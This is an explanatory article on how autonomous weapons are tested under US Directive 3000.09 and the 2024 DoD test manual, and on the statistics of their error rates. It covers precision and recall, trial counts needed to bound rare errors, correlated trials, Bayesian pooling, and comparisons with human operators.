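# Testing autonomous weapons: how error rates are measured and whether machines should have to beat human operators

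## What is tested, what counts as an error, and what the rules require

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Examples include ship-mounted guns that fire at incoming missiles on their own, and drones that circle over an area until their software recognises a vehicle of a given type. No person confirms the individual attack, so engineers, testers and lawyers have to judge beforehand how often the weapon will attack the wrong thing. They rely largely on tests, and what a test result means depends on what the testers counted as an error and how many errors the rules allow. The United States has published detailed rules on how to test these weapons, but the rules do not set a permitted number of errors.

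### Which weapons count as autonomous

The definition above follows the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which classifies weapons by the operator's role. A weapon that attacks without waiting for a person's consent is autonomous even if that person is watching and can stop it. The directive calls this type "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, even if software finds the candidates, ranks them and steers the missile over the last kilometre.

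Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a particular model of tank does not. A missile that an operator sends after one column is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to look for any tank of a given model is autonomous, even if both use the same camera and recognition software. The testing problem also differs, because the Department relies on tactics to keep everything except the chosen target out of the view of a "fire and forget" missile's seeker, whereas an autonomous weapon's software has to distinguish targets from everything else in its search area.

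Some analysts think the definition, as people now read it, is too narrow. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, that it should also cover the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. A trial of the drone alone would miss any error that begins in the software that chose its target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, makes a more modest case for revision.

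### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one decision to attack a target and the attack that follows. Suppose an operator launches a drone to find and destroy tanks inside a marked area during the next half hour.

The drone's software first marks regions of the camera or radar data that may contain an object. It can overlook a tank under netting, which is a missed target, meaning a lawful target that the system fails to detect, identify or attack. It can also mark a sun-warmed rock, but this does no harm unless the later steps fail to reject it.

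Next the software classifies the object, for example as a tank, truck or tractor, usually with a score for how well it fits the category. The software can mistake a tractor or an inflatable decoy for a tank. Testers describe performance at this stage with three measures. Recall is the share of real targets that the system identifies as targets. Precision is the share of objects identified as targets that really are targets. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system identifies as targets.

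Identification means determining whose tank it is and whether the commander wants to attack it. An image is often not enough, since both sides may use the same model. The system also needs other information, such as radio transponder signals, the positions of friendly units, maps and target lists, any of which can be wrong. People also misidentify targets when they rely on the same kinds of information. The news outlet NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that US forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that their data listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date.

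In a simple design, the software orders an attack if the score exceeds a threshold and the object is within the permitted area and time. Engineers set the threshold before the mission. Raising it means the drone will attack fewer tractors but let more tanks go, and lowering it does the reverse. No setting removes both kinds of error unless the recognition improves.

Errors can still occur during the attack. The tracker may jump from the tank to a car that passes in front of it, or the warhead may hit the tank and kill people in the bus beside it. The last step is aborting the attack if circumstances change. If civilians walk into view ten seconds before impact, the software has to detect the change in time to turn the weapon away. If a supervisor sees them first, the order to stop has to get through enemy jamming. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to end an engagement or obtain further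 input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the commander's limits of time, place and circumstance.

A system can classify a target correctly and still attack someone it should not, because legal status also depends on conduct, on who is inside a vehicle and on what has happened in the past few minutes. A classifier that labels a uniformed man with a rifle "soldier" is correct, but the law of war forbids attacking him if he has raised his hands to surrender or if wounds have left him unable to fight. Ambulances are harder still to judge. An ambulance that carries wounded fighters keeps its protection, and one that carries healthy fighters to the front can lose it, though as a rule only after the crew has ignored a warning from the other side. The two vehicles may look identical from the air.

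This affects measured error rates because testers score a system against labels that people have attached to the test images. If the labels record "soldier" and "ambulance" but not whether the soldier is surrendering or how the ambulance is being used, a system could score perfectly and still attack surrendering soldiers. A false engagement here means an attack on a person or object that should not have been attacked, such as a civilian, a friendly unit or a decoy. To count false engagements, testers have to stage the difficult cases and record the right answer for each.

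The U.S. Department of Defense's official term is slightly different. An "unintended engagement" is a strike on people or things that the commander or operator did not mean to target, and the term also covers excessive collateral damage. The main part of this definition depends on intention, so under that part a weapon that destroys exactly the building its commander chose has made no unintended engagement, even if the building turns out to be a school. The two terms overlap in most cases, including the tractor and the friendly tank, but a tester who counts only departures from the commander's intention will miss errors that the commander also made.

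### The kinds of test

A developmental test takes place while a system is being built, to find faults and check that it meets its specifications. For a drone designed to recognise tanks, engineers might run the recognition software on stored images, then fly the drone over a range with parked vehicles. In an operational test, which comes later, typical military users operate a production-like system under realistic conditions that include a simulated enemy. A drone can meet its specification for recognising tanks and still fail this test because soldiers set the search area wrongly or the simulated enemy parked its tanks inside barns.

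Live-fire testing examines whether a weapon destroys what it hits and whether a system survives enemy fire. For weapons that depend on artificial intelligence (AI), American testers now also count attacks on the software as threats to a system's survival.

Verification checks that engineers built the system according to its design, and validation checks that the design suits the intended use. The staged ambulance shows the difference, since software can match its specification exactly even when the specification contains nothing about protected vehicles.

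Any result holds for the operating conditions in which testers obtained it, such as terrain, weather, range, viewing angle, camouflage and jamming. Testers often divide these into test cells. Each cell is one combination of conditions, such as tanks in woodland, in fog, at two kilometres, and has its own error rate. An average over all the cells can hide one in which the weapon fails badly, and an enemy who discovers that weakness will try to fight in those conditions. Drones that run the same program can also have correlated errors. A thousand of them share the program's blind spots and can make the same mistake on the same day, so they do not behave like a thousand independent shooters.

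One way to turn test results into a judgment is to write an assurance case, a structured argument that links the evidence to a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its writers must spell out the steps from "the drone made few errors on the range" to "the drone is fit for use in this region against this enemy", so critics can challenge a particular step.

When states that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, Article 36 requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts such reviews under its own policy. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding. Reviewers must consider, among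 other things, whether users can direct the weapon at lawful targets. If the weapon selects its own targets, they can hardly answer that question without test data. Their approval covers the weapon's expected uses but does not settle whether any particular attack is legal. The people who order an attack remain responsible for its legality.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new version, called it "not a major policy change" and pointed out that it prohibits no particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision was not radical, and judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

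Its central testing rule calls for rigorous verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational tests. Together with training and doctrine, these must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic environments "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This is a demanding standard on paper, because an adaptive adversary changes its behaviour once it has seen the weapon work. A trial against a fixed set of parked vehicles would not meet it.

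The phrase "sufficient confidence" was new in 2023. The corresponding passage in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required the measures to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated. The new wording is more accurate because no finite number of trials can guarantee that a weapon will never attack the wrong thing. However, the section on testing in the 2023 text still opens with the aim "to ensure" proper function. The directive also doesn't define "sufficient" with the two numbers statisticians use to express confidence in a weapon: an upper limit on the error rate and the degree of confidence that the true rate lies below it.

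The directive is similarly unspecific about failure. It requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The Pentagon thus openly accepts a trade-off between false engagements and missed targets, but does not state how many of one it would accept to avoid the other. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering is assigned to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements", but only for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. For the AI itself, the official works with the Pentagon's chief AI officer on testable requirements for a set of ethical principles, one of which is reliability.

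Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three reviews it again before fielding. At the second review, they must verify that the tests assessed performance under realistic conditions, with a thoroughness that matches the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. They must also see a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct bad behaviour. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but this waiver does not extend to the separate section on testing.

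### The 2024 test manual

The directive sets out duties, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December, details operational and live-fire testing. Its most important provision requires testers to withhold a separate set of data from developers. Developers train a model on one set of examples and tune it on a second, the validation set. Developers and testers share a third, the test set, to assess the finished model. The withheld set is a fourth, and it must have no items in common with the other three. Developers who can see the data used to score a system will fit the system to it, often without meaning to, and the score will then overstate how well the system handles anything new.

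The withheld set must represent real operations, include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. Some or all of it may be synthetic, so testers have to establish that it is realistic. The manual suggests ways to judge whether the set is good enough, such as measuring how far it differs from the training data and how closely it matches the place where the weapon will operate.

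Test plans must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and must describe how testers will derive others to suit the mission. Testers also have to evaluate the model inside the complete weapon. This is sensible because engineers often compress a model to fit the small computer on board, which may make it perform worse. The manual also warns that training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models on different runs. A test result therefore applies only to the trained version that was tested.

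The live-fire rules also cover attacks on the AI itself. Testers must include evasion (an enemy feeding the system deceptive inputs), data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train or test it), and attempts to question the system or extract information from it. After fielding, the program needs a monitoring plan, criteria that trigger new tests, and timely detection of "data drift", the growing difference between what the sensors now record and what the model learned from. Testers must support tools that raise an alert, disengage the weapon or return it to an earlier version when problems appear.

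Despite its broader title, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which people label the examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, or to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The Pentagon promises to extend the manual to these when test procedures for them mature. A weapon that learned its attack manoeuvres by reinforcement learning would still fall under the general duties in Directive 3000.09, but the manual contains no procedures for testing it.

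Neither the directive nor the manual gives a numerical error limit. The manual mentions "required performance metrics" that each program defines when it writes its requirements. A given weapon may well have a limit, but outsiders have no common figure to compare it with. One candidate for that figure is a human baseline, the measured performance of human operators on the same task.

### The revision under way

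The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no new text appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 directive is the latest known version. The memorandum gives some idea of the update's direction. It criticises earlier "undue bureaucracy" and calls for faster adoption, but it also demands that AI systems be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which goes beyond what most tests attempt. It also gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for national security AI.

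Views of the revision differ. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would move too fast. Horowitz, by then out of government, was less worried, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. The military does have that incentive, but it is stronger for some errors than for others, because a unit will be disappointed if its drone misses tanks but may not be if the drone hits a tractor.

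Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S.4656) in the U.S. Senate on June 2, 2026. Before the military deploys a high-consequence AI application, which includes any autonomous weapon, the bill would require a senior official to ensure that it has completed realistic developmental and operational tests, with adversarial conditions "where feasible". The bill would also ban autonomous weapons except for a short list, chiefly supervised defences against incoming attacks. For the listed systems, the Secretary of Defense would have to certify rigorous testing under conditions that reflect the intended environment and "reasonably anticipated adversary countermeasures". These clauses do not specify an error rate.

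*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The bill would write the Pentagon directive's review process into law, add testing criteria and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would require systems to function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", which repeats the directive's wording. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang considered final passage of the Senate language uncertain. If it passed, the Pentagon could no longer drop the testing standard by rewriting the directive, but the standard would still be expressed in words rather than numbers.

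### Other countries and the United Nations

Allied rules are similar. The British Ministry of Defence set out its rules on dependable military AI in Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, summarises the British position as "appropriate human oversight", within a wider policy of "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. Under that policy, AI systems should also be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use require clear human responsibility and appropriate judgment and care. The NATO reliability principle closely follows the American one and requires AI applications to be tested and assured within well-defined uses throughout their life cycle.

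China has published less about testing. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, it proposed prohibiting a narrow class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose features include being impossible to stop once started. It asked that acceptable weapons be reliable and that people be able to suspend them at any time, but an outsider cannot derive a test from these requirements.

The Geneva talks have produced one agreed provision on the subject, a non-binding principle that makes risk assessment part of the design, development, testing and deployment of autonomous weapons. It is one of eleven guiding principles that the participating states endorsed in 2019. Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove. In November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules, but did not decide whether they will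 be legally binding.

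## How an error rate is calculated and how much testing it takes

Before testers can apply a limit to a weapon's error rate, they have to decide which errors to count and what to divide them by. They then need enough trials to show that the weapon stays under the limit. For rare errors, that can take thousands of trials, and far more if the limit has to hold in every kind of terrain and weather.

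### The four outcomes

Suppose a drone flies over an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which ten are tanks and 990 are trucks, tractors and cars. The software either identifies a vehicle as a tank or does not, and it can be right or wrong in both cases, so there are four possible outcomes. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, the expected numbers are as follows.

| | Identified as a tank | Not identified as a tank | Total |
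|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 9 (true positives) | 1 (false negative) | 10 |
| Other vehicles | about 20 (false positives) | about 970 (true negatives) | 990 |

Petty (2025), in *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*, a presentation from a project that the U.S. Army sponsored, sets out the standard formulas:

- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 9 ÷ 10 = 90%
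- False positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives) = 19.8 ÷ 990 = 2%
- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 9 ÷ 28.8 = 31%

More than two-thirds of the "tanks" are therefore something else. The false positive rate looks small, but it applies to 99 times as many vehicles as the recall does. The share of real targets among all the objects, here 1%, is the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

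precision = *bR* ÷ (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

If testers instead put 500 tanks and 500 other vehicles on a range, the same software, with the same recall and false positive rate, would have a precision of 98%. Petty objects that scores from a single test set don't show how a system would score with a different share of targets. Testers can avoid this problem by measuring recall and the false positive rate separately, then calculating the precision for the mix of vehicles they expect. To reach a precision of 90% where only 1% of vehicles are tanks, the drone would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, a twentieth of its current rate.

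Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is even less useful. The drone in the example has an accuracy of 98%, but software that never identified anything as a tank would score 99%.

### Errors per vehicle, per attack or per hour

The same 20 false identifications can produce very different error rates. The drone misidentifies 2% of the non-targets it sees, and 69% of its identifications are false. If the flight lasts half an hour and covers 50 square kilometres, the drone also makes 40 errors per hour, or 0.4 per square kilometre. An engineer comparing two recognition programs wants the rate per vehicle, while a commander wants to know how likely the next attack is to be a false engagement. If the drone carries one warhead, meets the vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it identifies as a tank, that probability is 69%.

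Error rates per hour and per square kilometre depend on traffic as much as on software. They are close to zero over an empty desert and much higher over a motorway. In an area without tanks, every attack is a false engagement, regardless of the system's recall. If a drone sees 100 civilian vehicles there and has a 2% chance of mistaking each one for a tank, it has an 87% chance of making at least one such mistake (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), assuming its errors are independent.

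With video, the error rate can also be calculated per frame. A camera that records 30 frames a second will photograph a truck 300 times in ten seconds. If one high score in any frame is enough to trigger an attack, and errors in different frames are independent, an error rate of 0.1% per frame becomes 26% per truck. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so the software tends to get them all right or all wrong. But the rate per frame alone doesn't show how often the system would wrongly attack a truck.

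Errors also accumulate over the steps of an engagement. Suppose the drone detects 95% of tanks, correctly classifies 95% of those it detects, confirms the identity of 95% of those it classifies correctly, and attacks the confirmed tanks, hitting 95% of them. It hits only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of all the tanks, even though each step succeeds 95% of the time.

Extra checks can reduce false engagements, because a non-target such as a tractor has to pass all of them before the drone attacks it. If classification lets through 2% of non-targets and the identity check rejects nine-tenths of those, 0.2% remain. Multiplying the rates this way works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. An inflatable decoy that fools the classifier may well fool an identity check that uses the same camera, and then the second check removes very little. Some false engagements begin only during the attack,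 after these checks. A test of the classifier alone will not find them, and testers have to add them to the total.

### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Changing the score threshold to reduce false identifications increases missed targets, and vice versa. Here are four invented settings for the drone, again with 10 tanks among 1,000 vehicles.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Tanks found | False identifications | Precision |
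|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.1% | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 0.5% | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 10% | 9.7 | 99 | 9% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for every possible threshold. The horizontal axis is the false positive rate and the vertical axis is the recall. A perfect system would sit in the top left corner, finding every target with no false positives. Software that guessed at random would lie on the diagonal, where recall and the false positive rate are equal. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, but raising the curve requires better recognition.

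One system is clearly better than another only if it has both a higher recall and a lower false positive rate. Suppose a human operator finds 78% of the tanks and mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for tanks. At a threshold of 0.5, the drone finds more tanks but makes twice as many false identifications, so neither is clearly better. At 0.7, the drone does better on both measures. A comparison at a single threshold can therefore miss an advantage. A developer can also hide a weakness by reporting the recall from one threshold and the false positive rate from another.

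When neither system is better on both measures, someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Petty recommends cost curves, which plot a system's expected errors, weighted by how bad each kind is, against the conditions of use, including the base rate. Suppose drone A has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, while drone B has 70% and 0.5%. In one purely illustrative set of weights, Petty counts a false positive as ten times as bad as a missed target. With 10 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, drone A misses 1 tank and makes 19.8 false identifications, for a weighted total of 199. Drone B misses 3 and makes about 5, for a total of 52.5. With 500 tanks among the 1,000, the totals are 150 for drone A and 175 for drone B. With the same weights, then, drone A is better for an armoured battle and drone B for a road full of refugees. Whoever sets the weights has to judge how bad a missed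 tank is compared with a dead tractor driver, and that judgement can't be derived from the statistics.

### What a flawless test can show

All the rates so far are true rates, which nobody knows because testers see only a sample. In *Binomial Distribution*, a report for statisticians at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, Collins (2010) imagines a client who has had three successes in six runs and concludes that the success rate is 50%. That is the best estimate, but the 90% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 15% to 85%.

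The most welcome result, no errors at all, is also easy to misread. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a flawless test, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use the rule when they reported a series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

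"95% confidence" means that if testers used the method repeatedly, the upper limit would fall below the true error rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular weapon has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how good such weapons usually are.

For an error rate limit of 5%, or 95% reliability, the test needs at least 59 trials without an error, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05 and 0.95⁵⁸ is just over it. Stricter limits require more trials, and so does allowing one error.

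| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A short test can easily miss a rare error. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the calculation to safety tests of AI models. If a model produces a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, a test with 313 prompts will produce no harmful answers 73% of the time. The same calculation applies to a drone that attacks one civilian vehicle in every thousand it sees.

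A rule that allows no errors can also fail weapons that meet the limit. A drone with a true error rate of 1%, a fifth of a 5% limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without an error. Testers can give it a fairer chance by running more trials and allowing a few errors. They should not repeat the 59-trial test until the drone passes, because a drone with a true error rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing a single test but a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The test report should therefore include the number of attempts with the final score.

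Multiplying the reliability limits for each step of the engagement chain understates the reliability that the tests support. Suppose each of the four steps has completed 59 trials without an error, which supports 95% reliability for each. Multiplying the four limits gives 81% for the chain. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes how the pessimism of each limit compounds. If the steps fail independently, the data support 95% for the whole chain, because the chance of seeing no error in any of the trials depends only on the product of the four reliabilities. The simplest way to avoid both the problem and the assumption of independence is to test complete engagements from detection to impact.

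### When trials are not independent

All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the weapon will operate. A data set can contain fewer independent trials than its size suggests. *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a reconnaissance robot, notes that repeated camera frames from one exposure are not necessarily separate trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, says that robot trials may also be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator.

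When errors within a pass are correlated, statisticians can estimate the effective number of trials by dividing the total number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of images per pass and *ρ* is the correlation. For example, 600 images from 60 passes over a range, with ten images per pass and a correlation of 0.8, carry about as much information as 73 independent trials. If the system made no errors, a developer who counted all 600 images as independent trials would report an upper limit of 0.5% on the error rate, when the evidence supports a limit of about 4%.

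Adding images from the same 60 passes barely helps. Testers need more passes, on different days and with different vehicles.

### The price of detail

Measuring one error rate for all conditions takes relatively little testing, but the result may be of little use to a commander who has to fight in fog. Suppose testers want separate results for 5 terrains, 4 kinds of weather, 4 ranges, 3 states of camouflage, and the presence or absence of decoys. They would have 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 480 test cells. Showing 95% reliability in every cell would take 59 flawless trials per cell, or 28,320 in total. Showing 99% reliability in every cell would take 143,520.

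The figure of 28,320 trials is optimistic, because a weapon with a true error rate of 1% in every cell would still make at least one error in about 215 of the 480 cells, and each of these would need more trials. If the true rate were instead 5% everywhere, about 23 cells would still pass by luck. To keep the chance of passing even one such cell below 5%, testers would need 179 flawless trials per cell, or 85,920 in all. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes the same problem, in which splitting a fixed budget among more groups leaves fewer observations in each, while the permitted error for each has to shrink.

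Real conditions involve more than five factors. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists many, including sun angle, humidity, vegetation, wildlife, bystanders and enemy actions, and estimates that there are "billions to trillions" of possible combinations, which is more than anyone could test.

A smaller alternative is to draw 59 trials at random from the expected mix of conditions. If all succeed, the average reliability over that mix is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. But at least 421 of the 480 cells will have had no trial. If the cells are equally common, a weapon that always fails in one of them loses only 0.2 percentage points of average reliability.

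#### Pairwise designs

Testers can run far fewer tests if they cover every pair of conditions instead of every combination. Each terrain then appears with each kind of weather, each range with each state of camouflage, and so on. In the example, 20 well-chosen tests cover all the pairs. Fewer would not be enough, because terrain and weather alone make 20 pairs and each test covers only one of them.

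Studies of software faults support this method. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the U.S. standards institute NIST, reports that most failures depend on one or two factors, and progressively fewer depend on three or more. NIST warns against testing only pairs, since many failures appear only when more than two conditions coincide, and recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. The method saves the most tests when there are many factors because, according to NIST, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. With just five factors, the saving shrinks quickly as the combinations get larger. Covering every combination of four would take at least 240 tests, half of the full 480.

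The Department of Defense's 2024 test manual mentions combinatorial testing as one method testers can use. It suits ordinary software bugs, which appear every time the right conditions coincide, so one test in those conditions finds them. But recognition errors often occur by chance. If a drone misidentifies 5% of tractors in fog, a single test in fog will miss the problem 95% of the time. There is also less reason to expect neural networks to follow the pattern that NIST found in conventional programs. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on deep learning, describes the small number of interacting factors as an assumption of the method, and notes that existing versions are designed for coverage and do not predict how the interactions affect the model.

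Twenty tests can therefore reveal gross faults but cannot establish an error rate for each cell. Testers need many repetitions and a statistical model to estimate those rates. If each factor changes the odds of an error by the same proportion regardless of the other conditions, the model has 14 numbers to estimate instead of 480, and every trial in fog contributes to the estimate for fog. This reduction is lost if fog has no effect over grassland but causes many errors over snow, because the model then has to include that interaction.

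#### Bayesian pooling

Testers can also save trials by using what they already know. In Bayesian statistics, they express this knowledge as a probability distribution for the error rate, called the prior, and update it with each new result. A simple prior has the same effect as a set of earlier trials. If a team has 80 flawless simulated engagements and judges each to be worth half a live one, it starts with the equivalent of 40 flawless live trials and needs only about 19 more to reach the 5% limit.

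The result then depends on counting two simulations as one live trial. If the simulator lacks the decoy that fools the drone, the 80 simulations provide no evidence about that error. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) examines this use of prior knowledge when the new test has produced no errors, which is when the prior carries most weight. A sceptic and an enthusiast with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same 19 live trials, so a careful test report would give the result under both priors.

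The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) accepts the approach in principle. Its *Reliability Test Planning Guidance 3.0* tells programs not to pool data from different test events and average them, and refers them to Bayesian methods instead. In a pooled average, where each trial counts equally, 500 trials on a sunny range would far outweigh 20 in a realistic exercise.

Bayesian models can also share information between test cells by pulling the estimate for each cell towards the average for similar ones. This improves estimates from sparse data if the cells are in fact similar. The method works worst for a cell that looks ordinary but has an exceptionally high error rate, because the model will pull its estimate towards the lower average.

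Sequential tests save fewer trials but require fewer assumptions. Testers check the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough, using rules that account for the repeated checks. *Physical AI* reports that one such method for comparing robots cut the number of trials by up to 32% without losing accuracy.

#### Reliability growth curves

Developers fix faults as they find them, so early failures come from a version of the weapon that has since changed. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) explains that reliability growth models estimate or predict how a system improves as testing continues. The most common ones rely on a pattern that engineers have observed in many machines. ReliaSoft's software manual *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* describes it as a straight line on a graph of the average time between failures so far against test time, with both on logarithmic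 scales.

In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures by time *t* is *λt*^*β*, and a *β* below 1 means that the system is improving. Suppose a drone makes 20 errors in its first 100 flight hours and has made 80 after 1,000. Then *β* is about 0.6, and the model's estimated error rate falls from one every 8 hours at 100 hours to one every 21 hours at 1,000. If the trend continues, the rate will be one every 52 hours at 10,000 hours. A manager can use this trend to see whether a program is likely to meet its target before the money runs out.

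The assumptions behind reliability growth models fit machinery better than AI. According to ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended*, the standard model assumes that engineers fix faults during the test, and it needs an extension if they save the fixes for later. Most growth models also do not account for changes in the environment, according to the Department of Defense guidebook. Strengthening a bolt rarely weakens the rest of a missile, but retraining a neural network on more pictures of tractors also changes how it responds to everything else. New errors can replace old ones, so only a new test can show whether the total has fallen. A projection from the growth curve should be treated as a forecast, not as a substitute for trials of the final version.

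#### An enemy who reacts

An enemy can change tactics after the test, and no design or model removes that problem. Directive 3000.09 calls for confidence against adaptive adversaries, but a sample from today's conditions is informative about tomorrow's only if the two are alike. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* distinguishes this problem from the number of trials a stricter test needs. In one of its examples, ruling out a rise of one percentage point above a rate of 45% takes about 22,942 trials on average, against a budget of 40. Even that test cannot limit the effect of an attack that begins after the observations end. Testers can cover more conditions by having people play the enemy and try new tactics, but the resulting error rate still covers only the tactics they thought of.

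### Showing that a machine beats people

Comparing a weapon with a human baseline takes more trials than checking it against a fixed limit, because both error rates are uncertain. The difference between them is usually smaller than either. For error rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the approximate number of trials for each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)².

The factor 7.85 reflects two conventional choices. The test should have only a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference, in either direction, when the groups are equally good, and an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting the assumed difference when it is real.

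Suppose human operators make errors in 10% of engagements and the machine in 8%. Testers need about 3,200 trials per group to detect the difference. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, they need about 4,700, even though the machine errs half as often as the people. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials. Larger differences take far fewer trials to detect. *Physical AI* gives a figure of about 356 per system to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70%. For weapons, cost limits testing to far fewer trials than that. Telford, in an article on missile testing from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, notes that tests often destroy expensive devices, so clients want to know the smallest acceptable number of tests.

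Small tests often cannot show which of two systems is more reliable. *LEAF* (2026) tested AI models that control robots on 120 task instances each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 47.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's success rate ran from 41.2% to 58.8%.

Testers can run fewer trials by giving people and machines the same scenes, because only the scenes where one errs and the other doesn't affect the difference between their error rates. Suppose both err in 6% of scenes, only the person errs in 4%, and only the machine errs in 2%. The error rates are still 10% for the person and 8% for the machine, but about 1,200 shared scenes are enough to detect the difference.

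Testing human operators is further complicated by differences in skill. If 20 operators each judge 160 scenes, the 3,200 answers are not independent. With a correlation of only 0.02 between answers from the same operator, they carry as much information as about 770 independent answers. Estimating the error rate of operators in general therefore requires testing more operators, and adding scenes for the same 20 is a poor substitute.

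### Showing that a machine is not much worse

A weaker standard is non-inferiority, which requires evidence that the machine is not worse than people by more than a stated margin. If operators have an error rate of 10% and the margin is 2 percentage points, testers have to show that the machine's rate is below 12%. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests human performance as a benchmark and uses the phrase "comparable or superior effectiveness". Showing that a machine is superior requires the test in the previous section, while showing that it is comparable requires a non-inferiority test, for which the guidebook does not propose a margin.

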